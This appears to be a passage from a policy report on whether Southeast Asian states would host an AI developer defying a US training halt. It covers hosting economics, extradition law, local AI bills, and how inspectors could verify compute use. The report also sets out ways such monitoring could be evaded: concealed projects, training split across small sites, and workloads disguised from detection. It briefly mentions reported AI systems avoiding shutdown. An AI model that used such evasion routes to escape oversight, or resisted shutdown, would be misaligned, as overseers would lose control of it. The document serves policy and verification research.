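American companies are also Malaysia's largest foreign investors, with about RM60 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times. Google alone plans to spend $15 billion in 2027 and 2028, mainly on new campuses in Selangor and Negeri Sembilan. It projects that construction will add an average of $1.1 billion a year to Malaysia's GDP and that the finished sites will sustain more than 9,000 jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Google to invest US$15 billion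 in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028*. Those jobs presumably include many outside the data centres.

A host that quarrelled with Washington might not lose Google outright, but Google could build in other countries first. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have many countries to choose from, and all three need the US government's goodwill. Washington would do more damage if it ordered them to cut off cloud services that Malaysian banks and ministries already use. But that would also drive customers across the region away from American cloud companies, so Washington would probably try tariffs and chip licences first.

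**Singapore** would risk its position as a base for American business. About 6,000 US companies operate there, according to CNA, and the government wants AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic to expand their offices. Keppel says its Singapore data centres are mostly committed to US hyperscalers, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Singapore also depends on American equipment for its defence. It has ordered F-35 fighters, trains pilots in the United States and gives the US Navy access to a base at Changi.

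**Thailand** is about as exposed to American trade as Malaysia. US imports from Thailand were $63 billion in 2024, according to US trade statistics, equal to about 12% of Thai GDP. Thailand is also a treaty ally and holds the annual Cobra Gold military exercise with American forces. It has more to lose in trade than in the alliance, because Washington would be reluctant to damage the alliance over a data centre and push Thailand further towards China.

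**Indonesia** has the least to lose relative to its size. The United States imported $28 billion of Indonesian goods in 2024, about 2% of Indonesia's GDP. Indonesia trains with American forces but has no alliance with the United States, and in 2025 it joined BRICS, the group that includes China and Russia.

| | US goods imports from the country, 2024 | As a share of its GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | $53 billion | About 12% |
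| Singapore | $43 billion | About 8% |
| Thailand | $63 billion | About 12% |
| Indonesia | $28 billion | About 2% |

All three countries also face proposed tariffs in the excess-capacity case, where headline rates for 14 economies range from 15% to 35%.

### Whether China could make up the loss

Malaysia needs both China and the United States as economic partners. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved about RM38 billion of investment by Chinese companies, nearly two-thirds as much as by American companies. It also bought RM352.8 billion of goods from China in 2025, almost a quarter of its imports, including many of the parts that its electronics factories need.

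However, Chinese data-centre customers would do little to protect Malaysia against American retaliation, because they come for American chips they cannot buy at home. If Washington stopped licensing chips for Malaysia because it sheltered a halted project, many of those customers would have less reason to stay. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports an estimate by the investment bank Natixis that more than 45% of data-centre capacity in both Malaysia and Thailand has links to China, against about 15% in Singapore.

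Thailand and Indonesia could rely on Chinese investment in other industries. Chinese carmakers have built electric-vehicle factories in Thailand, and Chinese companies own much of Indonesia's nickel processing. Those investments do not depend on American chips. But Beijing would have no obvious reason to compensate a host for sheltering an American developer unless China got the technology. A project with Chinese backing would also have the hardest time getting chips.

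### The sum for Malaysia

Hosting pays if:

gain > probability of US retaliation × cost of retaliation

Electricity for a 90-day training run on the 200 MW example cluster would cost about $65 million. At an assumed rent of $100 a month for each kilowatt of IT load, the landlord would receive another $60 million over the three months. If 70% of the $125 million total stayed in Malaysia, in line with AMRO's figure for operating costs, the country would gain about $90 million. Payments to the owner of the chips would add little if that owner were foreign.

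Malaysia would gain more if the project put up its own building. At an assumed $10 million per megawatt, the building and its cooling would cost $2 billion. At AMRO's 30%, $600 million of that would stay in Malaysia, bringing the total gain to $690 million.

An estimate by the Malaysian bank CIMB gives a rough idea of the cost of mild retaliation. In CIMB's worst case, the November 2026 chip rule could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027. That case assumes that data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. In an economy of RM2 trillion, the loss would be RM3.8 billion, or $930 million. A freeze on chip licences in retaliation over a halted project might do similar damage, on top of the effects of the rule, which is already in force.

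Suppose the United States retaliated more harshly by also imposing an extra 10% tariff on all Malaysian goods, including electronics, and Malaysia's exports to the United States fell by a tenth from their 2025 level. If half the value of those exports comes from work done in Malaysia, the country would lose RM11.7 billion ($2.85 billion) in a year. With the data-centre losses, the total would be about $3.8 billion.

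The table gives the highest probability of retaliation at which hosting would still pay.

| | Data-centre losses only ($930 million) | With the tariff ($3.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Project rents existing space ($90 million) | 10% | 2% |
| Project puts up a new building ($690 million) | 74% | 18% |

If Malaysia openly refused an American request to close the project, retaliation would be much more likely than not. Hosting a project in existing space would then be a bad bargain on any reasonable estimate. Even $90 million is a high estimate of the gain, because Johor's data centres are nearly full and the previous tenant also paid for rent and power. The gain from replacing that tenant might be close to nothing.

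The new building looks better, at least if retaliation is mild. But Malaysia's builders already have record orders, so some of the work would displace other projects. If half of the $600 million would have come from another customer anyway, the gain would fall to $390 million and the break-even probability to 42%. Demand from lawful customers is also likely to grow. Goldman Sachs estimates that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres, according to Sunnucks in *Data center diaspora*. Malaysia can probably fill its buildings without taking in anyone who is defying Washington.

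A large stake in the developer could make sheltering the project worthwhile. If retaliation were 80% likely and cost $3.8 billion, Malaysia would need to gain about $3 billion to offset the expected loss. A 1% stake in a developer worth $300 billion would be enough, provided Malaysia could sell the shares. A host that believed the company would soon have a decisive lead in AI might take that risk. This calculation leaves out the damage the model itself might do, including to the host's own people.

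Singapore would gain less than Malaysia because it has no room for the cluster. It could collect fees and taxes from the company's office but would risk its reputation with thousands of other American firms. Thailand's trade losses could be as large as Malaysia's. A tariff would do less harm in Indonesia, so the break-even probability would be higher there, but the country has no running site big enough to rent to the project.

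### An open project and a concealed one

Washington would probably make a request before it punished anyone, so Malaysia could let an open project run, collect some rent and close it when the threats became serious. By then Malaysia might have most of the money and would not yet have faced the full retaliation. A host that thinks this way would be slow to close the project but would not resist pressure for long.

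The host would have a better excuse if the project were concealed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that American officials discover the project and, if they do, a 20% chance that they punish a government that says it did not know. The probability of retaliation is then 10%, which is about the break-even point for a project that rents space if retaliation is mild. These numbers are guesses, but they show why a government might prefer not to inspect its data centres closely. Zaikariah and Loo found that neither governments nor operators know what a data centre's computers are doing.

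Concealment also removes the largest possible gain, shares or access to the model, because the government could not negotiate for either without learning about the project. If Malaysia passes its planned disclosure law, its government will also find it harder to claim that it did not know.

### A divided United States

The chance of retaliation depends mainly on the president, because his administration controls chip licences and much of tariff policy. A Commerce Secretary who had issued a halt under the FRONTIER Act would presumably use those licences to enforce it.

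If Congress passed a halt over Trump's veto, his administration would have to enforce an order he had opposed. A host might then put the risk of retaliation at 5%. If retaliation would cost $930 million, the expected loss would be about $47 million, less than the $90 million from renting out existing space. A halt ordered only by California would be even safer for a host, since the state controls neither tariffs nor chip exports.

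The host would have to expect those politics to last. A court could order the administration to act, the president could change his mind after an accident, and a new president will take office in January 2029. An investor in a data centre has to plan for ten years or more, but a developer that needs one training run may only care about the next three months.

### A halt that China joins

If China agreed to the same halt, the host would lose the option of turning to Beijing. A Chinese penalty could cost as much as an American one, because Malaysia's factories depend on Chinese parts. If China and the United States each inflicted $930 million of damage and acted together, the break-even probability for rented space would drop from 10% to 5%.

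Governments that call themselves nonaligned would also find it harder to justify their objections. Malaysia and Indonesia can object to an American order as one side's policy in a rivalry, but they could hardly say that about an order from both sides. An order from both would also give them more reason to believe that the danger was real.

If China stayed out of the halt and kept training its own models, the hosts could reasonably ask why only the American project had to stop. That would make it politically easier to refuse, but it would not reduce the tariffs.

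### States and operators with other interests

Johor would receive land and water payments from a new site, and local firms would get much of the building work, but the federal government would have to answer to Washington. A state could therefore want the project even when the country as a whole would lose. Google's plans for Negeri Sembilan show how attractive such investments can be to a state, since they include a water-treatment plant that will supply 65 million litres a day and then pass to the state government, according to Infobae's *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos* (2026).

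Johor could not shelter a project for long without federal help, because the federal government controls immigration and has the main authority over electricity. The state could slow enforcement of a halt, for instance by delaying local permits or asking for legal advice. But Johor has export factories that a tariff would hurt, so some of its leaders would not want to take the risk.

A data-centre operator's incentives differ from the country's, because the operator would receive the $60 million in rent while the rest of the country would pay most of the cost of a tariff. The operator would risk losing chips, loans and other customers. YTL Power, the Malaysian data-centre owner, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion ($1.3 billion), within days in November as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times. Suspicion alone was enough to cause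 that fall, which was more than 20 times the rent in the example. YTL says its arrangements comply with Malaysian and American rules.

A healthy operator would therefore turn the project away, but one close to bankruptcy might not. Natixis cites a model in which a cluster of Nvidia chips bought mostly with debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. If an operator with that much debt lost its Chinese customers when the transition period ends in February 2027, its owners might have little left to lose by accepting a halted developer.

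Their lenders would still have a lot to lose. Banks including Citigroup and Standard Chartered are already asking data-centre clients who uses their chips, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*. The banks could refuse to extend a loan or demand repayment well before the Malaysian government decided what to do.

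## Whether a foreign halt order would bind a project in the host country

The Malaysian government would need a legal ground to act against a halted project, and an American order does not provide one. The US government would have to use its power over the people, companies and money it can still reach, or persuade Malaysia to act under Malaysian law. A bank or landlord can still drop the project for business reasons, as far as its contract allows.

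### How far the home state's law reaches

International law treats making a rule and enforcing it as separate powers. Under the *territorial principle*, a state may regulate conduct on its own soil. Under the *nationality principle*, it may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. But it normally may not enforce those rules on another state's territory without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. FBI agents could not lawfully arrest an engineer in Johor or unplug a server there without Malaysia's permission, even if American law forbade the training run.

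Local courts would not enforce a foreign halt order. Malaysia and Singapore inherited the common-law rule that courts do not enforce another state's criminal, tax or other public laws. Thai and Indonesian courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments, even in commercial disputes. If the US Commerce Department fined the project $10 million a day, the department would have to collect the money outside these four countries.

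The developer might also argue that the halt did not cover Johor. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Congress could settle the point with one sentence in the law stating whether the halt applies abroad.

**The parent company** is the easiest target if it stays in the United States. A US court can order it to make its Malaysian subsidiary stop, since the parent appoints the subsidiary's directors. If the parent refuses, the court can fine it for contempt and have its American property seized.

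Directors and staff who are American citizens remain subject to American criminal law wherever they live. The State Department can revoke the passport of anyone facing a federal felony warrant, which may end that person's right to stay in the host country. The United States has less power over foreign engineers. An Indian citizen who works in Johor for a re-founded company could lose an American visa, but the nationality principle would not give the United States jurisdiction over that person's work.

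Washington has more reach through the financial system. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Most international dollar payments pass through American banks, so the company would soon struggle to pay suppliers in dollars. It could pay its rent in ringgit, but the landlord's bank might refuse the money for fear of losing its own access to dollars.

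Richardson and colleagues call cloud providers with American headquarters *jurisdictional hooks*, meaning companies through which a government can claim authority over a data centre abroad. They describe a proposal for such companies to keep records, check how AI developers use their computing power and enforce the rules. The United States and China already make their companies hand over data stored abroad. But Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, because several governments may claim authority over the same data centre and the operator may not cooperate. In Johor, the hook would cover a project in Google's data centre but not one that rented from a Malaysian or Chinese company.

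### Extradition and legal assistance

The home state could ask the host to arrest the founders and send them back. Most extradition law requires *dual criminality*, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. *Mutual legal assistance*, in which one state collects evidence for another, often has the same requirement.

| | Extradition to the United States | Legal assistance to the United States |
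|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 1995 treaty; the offence must carry more than a year in prison in both countries | 2006 treaty and a 2002 statute with a dual-criminality test |
| Singapore | 1931 treaty between Britain and the United States, which lists the offences it covers | No general treaty, but a statute allows help in return for a promise of reciprocity |
| Thailand | 1983 treaty; the offence must carry more than a year in prison in both countries | 1986 treaty; dual criminality not required |
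| Indonesia | No treaty; a 1979 law lets the government extradite at its discretion | No treaty; a 2006 law allows help on the basis of reciprocity |

The American half of the test would be easy to meet, since the FRONTIER Act as drafted in July carries up to ten years in prison. The host country's half would fail, because none of the four countries appears to make it an offence to train an AI model after a foreign government has forbidden it. Renting chips to train a model is ordinary business in Malaysia.

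Three export-control and sanctions cases suggest how the argument over a foreign halt order would go. American prosecutors accused Lim Yong Nam, a Singaporean, of helping to send 6,000 American radio modules to Iran. In 2012 Singapore's High Court refused to extradite him, finding that the alleged conduct was not an extraditable offence. Two years later Indonesian authorities detained him on Batam, and in 2016 Indonesia sent him to the United States without an extradition treaty. A founder whom Singapore refused to extradite could therefore still be detained and sent abroad after travelling to Indonesia.

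In March 2021, Malaysia extradited Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman, to the United States in a sanctions case. Its police had arrested him in May 2019. The case concerned luxury goods for North Korea, but American prosecutors had charged him with money laundering, which is also a crime in Malaysia.

In the third case, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in December 2018 at the request of the United States. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions on Iran, which Canada did not share. A judge ruled in 2020 that the alleged conduct amounted to lying to a bank, which is fraud in Canada. Meng made a deal with American prosecutors and went home in 2021, before the Canadian courts decided whether to extradite her.

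American prosecutors would therefore look for a crime other than violating the halt. If the founders lied to a chip supplier or bank, that would probably be fraud in all four countries. Engineers who copied their former employer's weights without permission might have committed a computer crime or stolen trade secrets. If a company moved its own weights and told its landlord the truth, prosecutors would have little to charge it with except violating the halt.

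Malaysia's lower house passed a Cybercrimes Bill on 1 July that would replace the Computer Crimes Act 1997 and give officers stronger powers (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026). It would also align Malaysian law with the Budapest Convention and the UN convention on cybercrime, which provide for cooperation over electronic evidence. The Senate had not passed the bill by the end of July. It could help American investigators trace stolen weights, but it would not make training a model a crime.

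Thailand's legal assistance treaty with the United States is unusually useful because it lets American prosecutors seek evidence of conduct that is legal in Thailand. They could ask for a landlord's records or its technicians' testimony. That evidence would help prove a case in the United States, but it would not force anyone in Thailand to stop the computers.

Extradition is also slow. Mun's took 22 months, long enough for seven 90-day training runs. But the police can make an arrest much sooner, because the treaties with Malaysia and Thailand allow detention in urgent cases while the requesting state prepares its papers. Losing two or three senior engineers in the first week might harm the run more than the eventual trial would.

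A host that wanted the founders gone could deport them. Deportation requires only that a foreigner has lost the right to stay, not that their conduct is a crime in both countries. A revoked American passport could be grounds for ending that right. Malaysia's Immigration Act limits the courts to checking whether officials followed the correct procedure. A host could not deport its own citizens this way.

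### AI laws in the four countries

Dual criminality would be less of an obstacle if the host countries made dangerous AI training a crime. None had done so by late 2026, although Malaysia and Thailand were drafting AI legislation.

**Malaysia** plans to introduce an AI Governance Bill in early 2027, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia plans first AI law in 2027 as scrutiny intensifies*. The draft still had to go to the Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia plans to tighten regulation of AI tech*. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) summarises the proposals that the National AI Office published in July. The bill would cover AI systems that companies design or develop in Malaysia, even if they sell nothing there, and its definition of a developer includes whoever trains the model. Access Partnership's *Malaysia’s proposed AI Governance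 Bill* (2026) says it could also affect foreign AI companies and data centres. The bill would therefore probably cover a project training a model in Johor, though the project's lawyers might argue that a half-trained model is not yet a working "system".

The proposals would ban AI systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. A halted developer would deny that intent, and its model would more likely count as *high risk*, meaning that it creates a risk of unintended harm. The developer would then have to assess the risks, keep records and ensure human oversight, but it could continue. A new Central AI Authority would supervise those assessments and investigate incidents, including near misses. Baker McKenzie's summary mentions findings that would "support corrective actions" but no power to stop a training run. The bill may change before it reaches parliament.

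Ministers could still add one, and they seem to share some of the worries behind a halt. Digital minister Gobind Singh Deo told parliament in October that the government knew of the risk, reported by Anthropic, of AI systems disobeying people or avoiding shutdown, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. Asked earlier that month about worldwide calls to slow AI development, he replied that the technology and the ability to control its risks must advance together, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, which relayed a report from the Malaysian news agency Bernama.

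Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟明年初提呈AI法案 砂推介首款自研AI晶片* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government must put controls, testing and human oversight in place before the use of more capable systems expands. Because this limit applies to use, a developer that trained a model in Johor and kept it private could argue that it had not expanded the model's use.

**Thailand** published a draft AI Act in July with more explicit enforcement powers, including suspending services and blocking AI systems in Thailand, according to Baker McKenzie's *Thailand draft AI Act seven key implications* (2026). But the draft exempts research and development before a company distributes a system or offers it as a service, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). A training run would probably qualify. If the act did apply, the regulator would need a minister's approval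 and then a court order to suspend a service temporarily. The maximum fine is 5 million baht (roughly $150,000), about the price of four of the project's 100,000 chips.

Singapore has relied on voluntary frameworks and testing tools instead of a general AI law. Indonesia has used ethics guidelines while it prepares presidential regulations on AI. Neither approach gives officials an obvious way to order a developer to stop training.

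Most countries without a leading AI developer are in a similar position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on general-purpose models in 19 countries and the European Union up to 30 July. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction it covered legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings, so Malaysia's new AI safety institute would be unusual if it could shut anything down.

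### Ordinary powers that could stop a run

Every government has other powers it can use to obstruct a company. The table covers a project in Johor. Its speeds are rough estimates because Malaysia has never used these powers against a training run.

| Power | Who holds it | Speed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | TNB, which the Energy Commission regulates | Minutes to disconnect a site, perhaps weeks to find a legal ground | Stops the run |
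| Work passes | The federal Immigration Department | Days | Removes foreign engineers |
| Trade permits | The trade ministry and customs | At once, at the border | Blocks the export of American chips, but not their use |
| Planning permission | Local councils in Johor | Months | Delays a new building; little effect on a finished one |
| Company registration | The Companies Commission and the High Court | Months, or less if the court appoints a provisional liquidator | Puts someone else in charge of the company |

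Disconnection is the only measure in the table that would certainly stop the computers. But the project or its landlord would have a supply contract, and a utility cannot normally cut off a customer that pays its bills and complies with its permits. Officials would have to find a breach, such as a false statement in the Task Force application, or use emergency powers. A landlord that wanted to stay on good terms with TNB might cut off the tenant's power itself if a minister asked.

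Cancelling work passes would be legally quicker but less effective. Engineers who moved to Bangkok could still run a cluster in Johor, with local technicians replacing failed parts. Losing the engineers would disrupt the project most at the start, when they have to get 100,000 chips to work together.

A Malaysian court can wind up a company that is used for an unlawful purpose or that threatens security or public order. Singapore has a similar rule that also covers the national interest, and its registrar can refuse to register such a company. But if a Singapore company ran a cluster in Johor, Singapore could close the company while the cluster kept running, although a liquidator could then cancel the company's lease.

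Thailand may soon have the most direct power over data centres of the four countries. Data centres there now need a licence from the telecoms regulator, and foreigners may own all of the licensed company. The National Law Review's *Implementation of New Regulatory Regime for Data Centers* describes a draft law that would add an operating licence from the digital minister. Existing operators would have to apply within 180 days of the licensing rules taking effect, and could keep operating unless the minister refused them a licence. At least half of the systems' supervisors would have to be Thai, which would make a secret project harder to staff. The draft is still before a parliamentary committee.

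The seven-class system that the Thai cabinet approved in November is further along. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand’s Cabinet Approves New Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026) explains that a committee will screen projects and monitor them once they open, and that a central dashboard will collect their permits and their electricity and water demand. The definition of a data centre includes those that companies build for their own use. At 240 to 300 MW, the example cluster would be in the top class, which covers sites of 200 MW or more and will face the strictest requirements. But officials expect to need about a year to write the detailed rules, and a site with a building permit from before 14 August can expand by less than 20 MW under the old rules.

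Indonesia's state electricity company could cut off a site much as TNB could. The digital ministry can block online services, and in 2022 it briefly blocked PayPal and the games platform Steam because they had not registered. A block would inconvenience a developer directing its cluster from abroad, who could still send staff to the site or find another connection.

### An American halt, a joint halt and an international agreement

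The host's legal position would depend on who ordered the halt.

| | United States alone | United States and China | Agreement the host has joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's legal duty to help | None | None, unless the UN Security Council acts | Yes, though it may need a new law first |
| Companies that must obey at home | American | American and Chinese | Those of every member, including local landlords |
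| Extradition for training alone | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Possible if members make it a crime |
| Inspections | Only if the host agrees | Only if the host agrees | As the agreement provides |

**A joint US–China halt** would close many of the gaps that a halt by the US alone would leave in Johor. Beijing could order Chinese chip owners not to rent to the project and Huawei not to supply it. China also has extradition treaties with Thailand and Indonesia, though these too apply only to conduct that is a crime in both countries.

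The two governments could also take the halt to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. If Britain, France and Russia did not block it and enough other members agreed, the Council could order all states to prevent large training runs, as it ordered them in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Singapore's law lets ministers carry out Council decisions by regulation. This would be the quickest way to create a legal duty in all four countries at once, but the major powers rarely agree to that extent.

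An international agreement would bind only the states that joined. In Malaysia and Singapore, a treaty does not change domestic law until the legislature acts, so a project might keep running for months after the signing. Once the host made large training runs a crime, dual criminality would no longer protect the founders, and the police could enter the building under local law.

### How inspectors could find a training run

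An agreement would also need a way to check whether members were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with the chips because they are easier to track than secret data centres. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. This needs no new technology, but the host country has to let the inspectors in. Malaysia would first have to find out who had imported its chips.

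Electricity use would be the first clue to what the chips were doing. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The example cluster would use 4.8 million, more than 1,300 times as much. But no one could tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, and Johor has other sites of similar size. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

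Inspectors would learn more from cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer has, how they are connected and how long they are used. Those records would not cover a project that ran its own chips in rented space. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from power, network and chip-activity data. It was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to disguise the work.

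Scher and Thiergart propose *compute accounting* to fill some of these gaps. A data centre keeps a log of what its chips did and proves enough of it to show that the remaining hours could not have held a forbidden training run. Suppose that the limit were 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed for the example cluster, it would reach the limit in:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days

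The cluster can supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a forbidden run would need about 28 million. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account convincingly for at least 87% of the chip-hours. Inspections every three months would not be enough unless the inspectors could trust the logs kept between visits.

Inspectors could check a log by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. Developers would not want their code and data to leak, so both sides would have to trust the data centre that did the rerun, which Scher and Thiergart admit is a lot to ask.

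Their more practical idea for Johor is to limit the connections between chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. That leaves enough capacity to send a chatbot's answers but not the constant stream of updates that chips share during training. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the customer's code. Malaysia would lose its training customers but keep much of its other business, including selling AI services, so it should find the limit easier to accept than a shutdown.

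A developer might respond by spreading the run over many smaller sites, which would give inspectors far more buildings to watch. Scher and Thiergart mention sites of about 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites would match the example cluster. One site would take about 230 days to reach 10²⁶ operations on its own, but several could share the work if methods for training across distant sites improve.

Counters inside the chips could eventually do much of this automatically. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years before enough chips had them. Even if work started now, they would not be widespread before 2032, so a halt in 2027 would have to rely on people, including inspectors and employees willing to report their employer. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and an anonymous tip started Singapore's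 server investigation.

Their proposals are meant to catch a government that is hiding its own programme. A runaway company cannot forge customs records or use soldiers to keep inspectors out, so it should be easier to find if the host helps. Without the host's help, foreign agencies would have only satellite images, chip sales records, intercepted messages and informants. Those might show that somebody was using a large cluster in Johor, but probably could not prove what it was computing.

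### States that stay outside the agreement

A state that wanted the project's business could refuse to join the halt. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes a plan for governments to ban training above a set amount of computing, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new ones. He accepts that states refusing to join would be a serious weakness. If they acquired enough chips, they could host the banned training runs. Researchers could also move to these states, as a project fleeing to Southeast Asia would.

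Those states cannot make advanced AI chips themselves. A handful of factories produce nearly all of them, and those factories depend on a few suppliers for memory and machinery. If the governments that control this supply allowed sales only to monitored data centres, a country that refused inspections would receive no more chips. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few holdouts. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all want more American chips than they have, so a threat to withhold them should influence their decisions.

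It would work much less well on chips the host already had. Barnett himself considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already in customers' hands, and he warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. The chips already in Johor would keep working for months without new deliveries. If the training run produced a dangerous model, later inspections could do little about it. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and nobody could verify that its owner had deleted every copy.

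Better training methods would weaken the reply further. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, about 33,000 chips could do the example cluster's work a year later, and they would draw 67 MW, slightly less than Oracle's site on Batam. At the fast end, fewer than 1,700 chips would be enough, and INF Tech reportedly arranged to use more than that in Jakarta in 2025. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, but here again researchers could move to a country outside the agreement.
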